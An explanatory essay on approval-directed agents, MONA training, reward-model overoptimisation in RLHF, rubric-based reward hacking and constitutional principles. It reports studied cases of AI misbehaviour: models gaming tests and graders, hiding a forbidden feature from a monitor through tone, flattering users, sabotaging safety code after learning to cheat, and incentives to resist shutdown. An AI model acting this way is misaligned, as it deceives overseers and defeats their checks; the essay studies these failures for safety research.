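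An agent that wants the library to thrive in twenty years has reasons to secure money, keep control and avoid being switched off in the meantime. An approval-directed agent has no future result to protect. Suppose the librarian tells it to shut down, but it believes it could do more good by continuing. It shuts down if it predicts that she would rate obeying more highly than continuing. In the off-switch game, the agent had less reason to defer as it learned more about the human's values. But if the librarian wants to be obeyed, an approval-directed agent becomes surer of this as it learns more about her.

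Christiano also expects these agents to fail gracefully. If Hugh feels apathetic and judges everything superficially, Arthur becomes a lazy assistant rather than energetically pursuing the wrong goal. Hugh would soon notice and correct this, unless he had approved of hiding it. In another post on Arbital, Christiano pictures the right behaviour surrounded by a large crater of behaviours that are good enough, such as asking the user what to do and not manipulating them. An agent that starts anywhere in the crater can improve from there.

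This safety limits the agent's foresight. An approval-directed agent playing chess makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even if it could find better ones. Its decisions have to look good to both of them, so they are limited by the weaker judge's ability. Christiano suggests that Hugh could instead rate smaller decisions, such as which lines of play Arthur should examine. Billions of well-judged small decisions could add up to much better chess than Hugh can play. But Hugh might not understand the resulting move, which would make it harder for him to tell whether something had gone wrong.

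The agent can also indirectly serve the overseer's long-run goals. If she thinks the library needs more political influence, she may approve of each step towards getting it. The design removes the agent's own reason to seek power, but the overseer must still recognise when an action would give the agent or its owners too much power.

### Whose judgement, and after how much thought

"The overseer" and "on reflection" need definitions. If the agent understands English well, its designers can ask it to predict how Hugh would rate an action from 0 to 1 after a few hours' thought. Otherwise, they may have to define approval through examples of ratings. Anyone who can enter false examples could then influence the agent, perhaps even before entering them if the agent predicts that they will.

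A few hours of thought at a desk are much easier to predict than centuries of thought in a simulation, and less likely to change what Hugh cares about. But they may be too short for him to understand a difficult decision. If designers train the agent on real ratings, someone has to do enough of this thinking to provide them. Christiano considers reflection lasting about a week, with help from existing AI systems, but leaves open whether this would inform people well enough.

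### Actions designed to win approval

Suppose a designer scans Hugh's brain, simulates him, and shows the simulation a description of every action Arthur could take. One of these descriptions may brainwash the simulated Hugh into giving that action the highest rating. The action might be harmless when Arthur carries it out, but Hugh would have approved it for the wrong reason. If designers use ratings from real people as training data, looking at such an action could distort a person's judgement and corrupt the data. Christiano notes that some researchers regard this problem as fatal to the approach.

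One precaution is to have Hugh judge single actions instead of long sequences, which leaves less room for an elaborate deception. Another is to give him enough help that he is a better judge than the process that generates the actions. Neither removes the problem, because even a crude process will eventually fool a good judge if it tries enough options. The amount of search therefore matters as much as how good a judge Hugh is.

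An agent could also pursue goals inside its own reasoning. For instance, it might run a calculation because this helps it to predict Hugh, and so treat accurate prediction as a goal. Christiano proposes making these internal decisions approval-directed too, so that Arthur runs a calculation because Hugh would approve of running it. Such an agent would have no reason to look for mistakes in Hugh's ratings, since he would not approve of the search. But his ratings of the internal steps could also contain mistakes, so the same problem may recur there. At some point the program must follow an instruction without asking what Hugh thinks, or it would never finish deciding anything.

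Training that selects agents for high ratings in tests may produce one that cares about something other than approval, much as evolution selected humans for reproduction without making them reliably pursue it. Christiano first thought that such training was unlikely to produce approval-directed agents. He later came to think it probably could, but treated the obstacles as a research priority.

Yudkowsky objects that an imitator with a slightly wrong model of people could do something lethal, and this objection also applies to an agent that predicts approval. Christiano again replies that this would take an absurdly bad prediction. But he also asks to what extent it seems absurd only because we are humans predicting other humans, and we can't answer that from experience with people.

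Wei Dai raises the problem that human judgement may itself be unsafe in unfamiliar situations, even if the agent predicts it perfectly. The librarian learned to judge plans by seeing ordinary ones. A new technology or an unusually persuasive argument could lead her to approve of something she should reject, and more time to think might only make her more confident in her mistake. An agent could bring her to that point through a series of actions that she approved, each a little stranger than the last.

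Christiano recommends changing the agent and its overseer gradually, because small changes are easier to predict. He also suggests that, when the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes give the highest rating to consulting the real Hugh, even if Arthur already knows the answer. This would catch some errors in Arthur's predictions, but not mistaken judgements that the real Hugh shares.

### Helping the overseer with copies of the agent

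A capable agent will eventually know things that its overseer doesn't. Christiano's proposed remedy is amplification, in which copies of the agent help the overseer to judge. In outline, it works as follows:

1. The overseer starts with a weak agent whose actions she can judge alone.
2. She takes several copies of it as assistants. When she faces a hard question, she divides it into smaller ones, gives these to the copies, and combines their answers.
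3. The designers train a new agent to reach the same judgements as this team, but much faster. This step is distillation.
4. She takes copies of the new agent as assistants, and the process repeats.

For example, the librarian might ask one copy to estimate the cost of selling the archive, another to find out who uses it, and a third to look for legal problems. If each round multiplies the thought behind a judgement by ten, three rounds turn one hour of thought into the equivalent of a thousand hours. The whole process is called iterated distillation and amplification.

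Several conditions must hold in every round. The questions must divide into parts the assistants can answer, and the overseer must be able to combine the answers without missing problems that appear only in the combined answer. The team must be a better judge than the new agent and have access to what that agent knows, or the agent could exploit something the team can't see. Distillation must preserve the team's judgement in new situations as well as in the training examples. Each overseer must recognise and approve of changes that would make her successor a better judge.

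If each round independently had a 5% chance of introducing a serious flaw that nobody could later correct, ten rounds would have about a 40% chance of introducing at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Better assistants might help find earlier flaws, but assistants trained on flawed judgements might also defend them. Gradual change therefore makes mistakes easier to notice only if people can check each round in a way that does not depend entirely on the previous round.

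Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, separates the goal of building approval-directed agents from these algorithms, which he has never expected to work very well. This separation seems right. If amplification failed, we would lose one way of producing a competent overseer, but that wouldn't show that predicted approval is the wrong thing to pursue.

### MONA

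Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tested a related idea without amplification. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a training method whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow later. MONA credits it only with its immediate reward plus the overseer's rating of how useful it looks for the future:

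- Ordinary training maximises the immediate reward plus the expected sum of later rewards.
- MONA maximises the immediate reward plus the overseer's rating.

Suppose the library agent first chooses a door counter and then runs the library for a month. The overseer rates an accurate counter 5, and it records 50 visits. She rates a faulty one 4 because it costs slightly more, but it counts everyone twice and records 100 visits. Ordinary training adds the rating to the recorded visits, which gives 55 for the accurate counter and 104 for the faulty one, so it reinforces choosing the faulty one. MONA uses only the rating to train this choice, so it reinforces choosing the accurate counter. The overseer doesn't have to notice the double counting, as long as she sees no advantage in the faulty counter.

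This prevents multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward by combining several steps that would not have earned it individually. MONA doesn't stop the agent from fooling the overseer about a single step. If she sees only the forecast visitor count for plan E, it will reinforce E.

### Three tests

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model judged whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Farquhar and colleagues told the first model to program badly so that training would have something to improve.

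After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training was cheating. On a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times with a list that was already sorted, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA model used Python's sorting function. It earned less of the reward used in training, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests. Both methods used the same rewards, and the pattern held across ten runs of each.

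The second test used invented loan applications. The model summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to accept or reject it. The data were biased so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one scored −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

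The MONA model scored about 0.4, and the model with ordinary training scored higher. The ordinary model had learned to describe the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh, and to use the tone when it made its decision. A monitor that looked for references to nationality almost never flagged any. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply and the MONA model's did not. In one run they accidentally rewarded the summary for mentioning nationality, and the ordinary model still hid it. They suspect that earlier training had made the model less likely to mention nationality openly, so the monitor's penalty may not have caused the concealment.

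The third test, Camera Dropbox, was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into the hole, but the episode ended when the camera detected a box going in. The designers wanted only one box in the hole. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both in, whereas the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended. MONA also corrected an agent that always cheated at the start of training, so it can remove cheating as well as prevent a new agent from learning it.

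Farquhar and colleagues then added random noise to the overseer's ratings. The agent needed to plan further ahead to do the task well, but some planning horizons still gave good performance without cheating. Cheating became more likely as the horizon grew. A designer could therefore trade some safety for competence by lengthening the horizon, but choosing it safely would require a cautious guess about how many steps the shortest harmful trick takes.

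### When the overseer looks at results

MONA works only if the overseer rates an action by whether it seems like a good idea, not by what it leads to. In the loan test, the researchers tried a rating that looks more objective. They had a fixed copy of the model decide on the loan using each summary, then rated the summary by how well that decision scored. The agent again learned to hint at nationality through its tone, because this led the copy to make decisions that scored well.

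Asking a better forecaster can cause the same problem. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden hint and correctly forecast a high reward, without telling the overseer that she would object to the method. An overseer helped by copies of the agent runs a similar risk, since she has to know both how strongly her assistants favour an action and why.

An overseer who never sees the result of the action she is rating has still learned from the results of earlier actions. If faulty counters have been followed by high visitor numbers, she may come to favour them without understanding why. Keeping results out of each rating reduces this feedback, but she still has her past experience, which she needs to be a useful overseer.

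### The cost in performance

An agent trained with MONA can still outperform its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if each rating equals the total future reward an expert would expect after taking over, the agent does at least as well as the expert. At every step it chooses an action at least as good as the expert's, assuming the expert would continue from there. The agent can therefore improve on imitation, but the guarantee concerns the reward the designers specified. If that reward is the number of recorded visits, the agent may only become better at producing visits.

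An agent trained with MONA will usually get less reward than one that plans over the whole task. In its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that top players first thought was a blunder and later considered brilliant. MONA would be unlikely to produce such a move, because an overseer who thought it was a mistake would rate it low. In Go this would be a pure loss, because the rules define winning exactly. When nobody can define the value, a surprising plan may be brilliant or may exploit an error in the score, and it could be worth giving up both kinds.

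An agent trained with MONA may still use a multi-step trick. The agent may take the first step by chance, or because that step looks useful for another reason, and then find that the second is immediately rewarding. Earlier training may also have given the agent aims that MONA doesn't remove.

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct most cheating. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes newer agents that hard-code answers to automated tests, reason explicitly about fooling the grader, and sometimes ignore instructions not to cheat. This strengthens the case for changing what training rewards. But an agent can hard-code a test's answers in a single step, and under MONA the overseer still has to deal with that.

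### Learned approval

The Camera Dropbox ratings came from a policy that already solved the task as intended. Designers would not have such a policy for a value they couldn't define. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced these ratings with learned ones. One simple classifier estimated the probability that an action was part of the intended behaviour, another estimated the probability that it was part of cheating, and the rating was the difference between the two.

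The first two rows below come from data released with the original experiment, and the third gives Heath's best result with a learned overseer.

| Training | Cheating | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal ratings | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned ratings | 0% | 11.9% |

The learned overseer prevented cheating, but the agent usually failed to do the task. An agent that can barely push a box has little opportunity to block a camera, so the zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety. Heath trained this agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most of his settings only once. With longer training, the agent might learn to do the task or to exploit the classifiers' mistakes.

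## Reward models and written principles in trained language models

Heath's learned overseer consisted of two small classifiers in a grid world. Companies that train language models learn approval on a far larger scale, mostly from people's comparisons between answers. Their method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, calls it widely used. In outline, it works as follows:

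1. A pretrained language model writes two answers to the same request.
2. A person says which answer is better.
3. After collecting many such choices, developers fit a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score and uses the scores to predict what people choose.
4. They train the language model to write answers that score well, usually with a penalty on KL divergence from the model they started with.

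Nobody defines "better" at any step, but the trained reward model can score any possible answer, and a computer can maximise that score. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of a 175-billion-parameter model without such training. The learned score must therefore capture much of what people want.

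### Turning choices into scores

Most reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores predict an even split. A lead of 1 point for A predicts that people choose A 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 points predicts 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

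Suppose people prefer A to B 80% of the time, and B to C 80% of the time. Each gap in score is then ln 4 ≈ 1.39, so A scores 2.77 more than C. The formula therefore predicts that people would choose A over C 94% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. The network similarly extends the scores to answers that nobody has read.

The formula also ranks options that people have left unranked. Suppose that, as in the small-improvement argument, people split evenly between the library's plans X and Y, and between an improved X and Y, but choose the improved X over the original 80% of the time. No set of scores fits all three results. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit predicts that people choose the improved X over Y 60% of the time, though they actually split evenly. The formula also treats disagreement between people as noise. If 60% of people like short answers and 40%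 like long ones, a single score favours short answers for everyone.

### Three answers

Gans gives a small example of how a useful reward model can mislead. A model can give three answers to a request. The reward is 0.6 times an answer's acceptability (the true value in this example) plus 0.4 times a spurious feature that people happened to reward, such as a confident tone.

| Answer | Base probability | Acceptability | Spurious feature | Reward |
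|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The reward model would look good in an ordinary test. Reward and acceptability have a correlation of 0.88 across the base model's answers, and the reward model correctly ranks 92% of pairs of different answers drawn from the base model. Its only mistakes involve answer 3, which the base model rarely gives.

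RLHF with a KL penalty reweights these answers exponentially, just as the library's plans were reweighted. The next table shows how the example changes as the temperature, λ, falls and optimisation pressure grows.

| λ | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.594 | 0.824 |
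| 0.035 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Training first replaces answer 2 with answer 1, which is a real improvement. It then replaces answer 1 with answer 3, and once λ is below about 0.008, the trained model is worse than the base model. The average reward rises throughout, so a developer who watches only the reward sees steady progress.

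Gans suggests that developers whose objectives may change should keep a broadly capable model and apply preferences afterwards by selecting among its answers. Once RLHF has concentrated a model on one mixture of helpfulness, honesty and style, it produces few answers that suit a user who wants a different mixture. But selecting afterwards can be slow and expensive, and it can still choose answer 3 if it uses the same faulty reward.

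### Best-of-n sampling

The simplest way to select is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the base model and returns the one with the highest reward, without changing the model. In Gans's example, average acceptability rises from 0.743 with one draw to 0.844 with four, then falls to 0.762 with 16. With 19 or more draws, it is lower than with one.

Researchers usually measure the optimisation pressure by the KL divergence from the base model, using the formula

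ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, the formula gives 2.7726 − 0.9375 ≈ 1.84. To derive the formula, let u be the share of the base model's answers that score lower than the chosen one. With a single draw, u is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. With n draws, the highest u has density n × uⁿ⁻¹, and the formula is the average logarithm of that density. The divergence grows slowly with n, to about 5.9 for 1,000 draws and 10 for 60,000.

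*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula gives only an upper limit on the true divergence. It is exact if no two draws can be the same answer. If a model has only two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2 ≈ 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. In Gans's example, the true divergence for 16 draws is about 1.01. The formula is close when each answer is so improbable that n draws hardly ever include a repeat, which is usually true of long texts. Beirami and colleagues also show that, by the reward model's scores, the best of n answers beats a single ordinary answer at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 94% for 16 draws.

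### The gold-model experiments

To measure how far they can safely optimise a reward model, researchers need to know the true value of many answers, and human ratings are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and defined its score as the true value. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against each proxy and checked the gold score throughout.

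The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two curves fitted the gold score well:

- Best-of-n sampling: d × (α − β × d)
- Reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α measures how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Both depend on the proxy. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the second at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, best-of-n would peak at d = 2.5, a divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 draws. At a divergence of 25, the whole gain would be gone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data from up to 1,000 draws, then tested it on up to 60,000, and the prediction held.

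Larger proxy reward models and more training comparisons raised the peak gold score, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence from the initial model as a smaller one's. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a divergence that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other. In these experiments, a KL penalty worked like stopping early and didn't raise the gold score at a given divergence.

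The fall also helps identify the mechanism. Normally distributed errors unrelated to the true value would have slowed the improvement but not reversed it, so Gao and colleagues infer that the errors either have a different distribution or arise from one of the other forms of Goodhart's law. However, the experiment measures disagreement between two networks, and the gold model labelled pairs without the noise and inconsistency of human raters.

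### Later measurements

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their model, the true scores of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the greatest possible average gain is

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that suit a particular request. If p is 1%, then 300,000 comparisons support a gain of at most 4.2 standard deviations, and 3 million support at most 4.7. With 300,000 comparisons, allowing a divergence above about 8.7 can't raise the limit.

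Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score grew roughly as √(ln M). For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, but a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact curve. Their theoretical model assumes that knowing one answer's value gives no information about another's, as does Marklund and colleagues' theorem about catastrophic proxies. Aouad and colleagues also located each peak using the gold score, which a developer would not have.

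A reward model that is more accurate on a fixed test can be worse to train on. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied judges that read two stories and name the better one. Their gold judge, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes, agreed with 79% of the votes in a separate test. They trained smaller judges on its verdicts, then used each judge's comparisons of new story pairs to train a story-writing model. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict and others answered at once.

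The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the judges that answered at once, at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the writer trained by the judge that answered at once reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge. With judges and writers of 4 billion parameters, that writer peaked at 961, while the reasoning judge's writer peaked at 803. By the end of the main run, the reasoning judge's writer had fallen to 501, below the 542 reached by a writer whose reasoning judge had no special training.

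These results call for caution because the gold judge also answers immediately, so it may favour the same answers as the other judges that do. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, and a limited follow-up with another judge was inconclusive. Raychev and colleagues therefore claim only that a judge's accuracy on fixed examples does not determine how well it trains a writer. Gans's example shows how this can happen, since a reward model can judge 92% of ordinary pairs correctly and still be wrong about the one answer that training will find.

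Overoptimisation also occurs in direct preference methods, which train the language model on the comparisons themselves instead of using a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score and found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline in judged quality and may have made it worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows overoptimisation, but each round brings a smaller gain.

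This rise and fall is not inevitable. A proxy that always scores answers one point too high still ranks them perfectly, so optimising it does no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists four possible patterns as selection becomes stronger: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that best-of-n sampling with a correctly chosen n is the best possible method, judged by how often its answer beats another's. It also gives a modified version whose performance does not fall as n grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* found that, on a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose and then fell with ordinary best-of-n but kept improving with its method of penalising uncertain scores.

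*Better Call Reward* (2026) shows that the harm can begin early in training. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, a legal reasoning model's reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while its accuracy on 84 separate examples fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, on a larger set of 320 examples, the model had gone from right to wrong on 141 and from wrong to right on only 4. Its answers had become 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon.

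### Recorded cases

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* explains that the update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Results from automatic tests and a small user trial had looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

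The proxy failed here even though the feedback came from real users. A user who presses a button approves of one answer at one moment. They may like being told that a bad plan is brilliant, and nobody asks them again after the plan has failed. The testers could recognise the problem without defining it, but their judgement carried less weight than the measurements.

Exploiting a reward can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training where the cheats worked. One cheat made the program exit early with a code that the grader counted as success.

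The model learned to cheat, as expected. At the same point in training, it became worse on tests unrelated to cheating, such as whether it would cooperate with malicious users. When asked to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary RLHF on conversations made the model behave well in conversations but not when it acted as an agent. The most surprising remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated, but most of the wider bad behaviour disappeared. Betley and colleagues had seen a similar effect when they presented insecure code as material for a computer-security class. What a model learns from a reward seems to depend partly on what the rewarded behaviour implies about the agent doing it.

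MacDiarmid and colleagues taught their model ways to cheat and chose tasks that allowed them, so the study doesn't show how often this happens in normal training. But cheating is now common enough to interfere with measuring what models can do. When an automatic grader counts a cheat as a success, somebody must decide how to interpret the score. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would take. Its June 2026 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol range from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how it scores attempts in which the model cheated. METR does not consider these figures robust.

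### Means mistaken for ends

Even honest and careful feedback can teach the wrong goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, in which case an assistant should cook more of them, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, in which case it should look for healthier ice cream.

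The mathematical example has three situations, which can be illustrated by a library seeking a grant. In an ordinary week, the reward is 0. About one week in 100, the library can apply for a grant. Applying costs 1, and receiving the grant the week after is worth 100. The library then returns to ordinary weeks. An agent that always applies earns 99 every 102 weeks on average, or about 0.97 a week.

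Suppose the reward model gives a week of applying a score of 5, because people are pleased to see an application under way. An agent that submits the application averages about 1.03 a week by the learned score, while one that revises it forever averages 5. An agent that maximises the learned score therefore never submits, and its true average is −1, the lowest possible.

This mistake follows from the usual way of fitting a reward model, which applies the Bradley-Terry formula to short sequences of events and assumes that people compare only the rewards they see. If they also consider what each sequence is likely to lead to, the reward model includes those expectations. Marklund and colleagues prove that when people compare single steps this way, a reward model fitted to unlimited data learns the long-run value of each situation instead of its reward. Potential-based shaping also moves reward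 to earlier steps, but it subtracts that reward when the agent moves on, so the agent gains nothing by waiting. By contrast, the mistaken reward model gives the agent the reward again every week.

The harm therefore depends on adding up the learned scores over many steps. A model that writes one answer and stops cannot collect the same reward twice. Under MONA, the agent doesn't add up the overseer's ratings, so she is supposed to include expected benefits in them. Designers who move a reward model from single answers to long tasks may need to change what they ask people to compare. Marklund and colleagues prove severe harm only for their three-situation example, but they expect it more widely where a valuable result is rare and the step before it is easy to repeat.

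### Scoring against a rubric

Developers can also write a rubric, which is a weighted list of criteria for a good answer. A language model then judges which criteria an answer meets. In the simplest version, the score is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria. For example, a rubric for a question about a fever might give 5 points for explaining when to see a doctor, 3 for a safe dose and 2 for advice on drinking water. An answer that meets only the first two criteria scores 0.8.

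People can read and correct a rubric, which they can't do with the inside of a reward model. But the judge model that applies the rubric may misapply it, and the rubric may leave something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured these two problems separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three more capable models from different companies checked the results.

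With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. Among the criteria the judge had just begun to credit, checked at intervals during training, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, this share stayed between 15% and 28%. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge lost a quarter of its gain after its peak, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

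The judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited points that were only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and length among the things that models learn to exploit in other rubric judges. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met but a stronger judge rejects, and warns that the stronger judge can also be wrong.

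A better judge did not solve the other problem. Strong judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric, but preferred the model from before training when they compared the answers without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Most criteria gave credit for including something in the answer, so adding material raised the score, and the rubric did little to penalise mistakes. One would expect this from the theorems about omitted features. The judges could still recognise the better answer overall, even though the rubric did not capture what made it better.

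Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the weak judge's failure without a panel. They measured how much the model's answers changed when it could see the rubric. This difference stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's score peaked, while the failure wasn't visible in the training reward. This measure detects when a model has stopped learning to meet the rubric, so it wouldn't reveal that the rubric itself is wrong.

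### Principles that leave their words undefined

Written principles can be much more general than a rubric. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model criticise and revise its own answers according to a short list of principles. The model then used such principles to choose between pairs of answers, and a reward model learned from its choices. These choices replaced people's judgements about harm, though people still compared answers for helpfulness. Human raters found the trained model less harmful than one trained on human feedback alone. But Bai and colleagues also found an example of Goodhart's law. With too much training, the model became harsh towards users who made harmful requests, or added stock reassurances to most of its answers to them.

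A general principle can be enough to shape a model's behaviour. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Kundu and colleagues trained models with essentially one instruction, to do what is best for humanity. The largest models generalised from it well enough to become mostly harmless and to express no interest in gaining power. More detailed principles still gave better control over particular harms.

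The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 relies heavily on words it does not define, such as "good", "wise" and "ethical". It states that they carry their ordinary meaning, whatever the correct philosophical account of that meaning turns out to be. This defines the words indirectly, by pointing to how people use them. It has the same weakness as "paper clip" in Petersen's questions, because ordinary usage fits many different rankings of difficult cases. Training will settle on one of these rankings, or on an inconsistent mixture of them, without anyone choosing it.

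The constitution accepts that rules make behaviour more predictable, make violations easier to identify, and are harder for a manipulative user to argue away. It includes a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to create weapons that could kill large numbers of people. Elsewhere it prefers judgement, because rules don't cover every situation and can defeat their own purpose when someone follows them rigidly. McDowell makes a similar point about good people.

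Anthropic's other reason is that a model may draw broad conclusions about itself from narrow training. If developers train it always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this does not help the person, it might learn to see itself as an agent that puts protecting itself before looking after people, and behave that way elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues' results make this more plausible, because training on one narrow behaviour changed many others, and giving a different explanation of the same behaviour removed most of the change. However, their study concerned cheating, and training on a harmless but rigid rule may not have such broad effects.

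The constitution also gives very high priority to Claude not undermining human oversight, ahead of its broader ethical judgement, because training may have given the model mistaken values without anyone noticing. Safety then depends less on the model having learned the right meaning of "good". A model with a slightly wrong idea of goodness may still let people correct it, if it has learned this priority more reliably than its other values.

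Anthropic uses the constitution to produce training examples, including rankings of possible answers. A ranking by a model given the constitution is still a proxy, and optimising against it can produce answers that only sound wise, just as the legal model learned to sound like a lawyer. Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison suggests that developers could check for this by asking people, or judges who have not seen the constitution, which of two answers is better overall, and watching whether their verdicts diverge from the constitution-based rankings as training goes on. To test the preference for judgement over rules, developers could train two copies of a model, one on rules and the other on the reasons behind them, and compare them in situations that neither set of examples covers.
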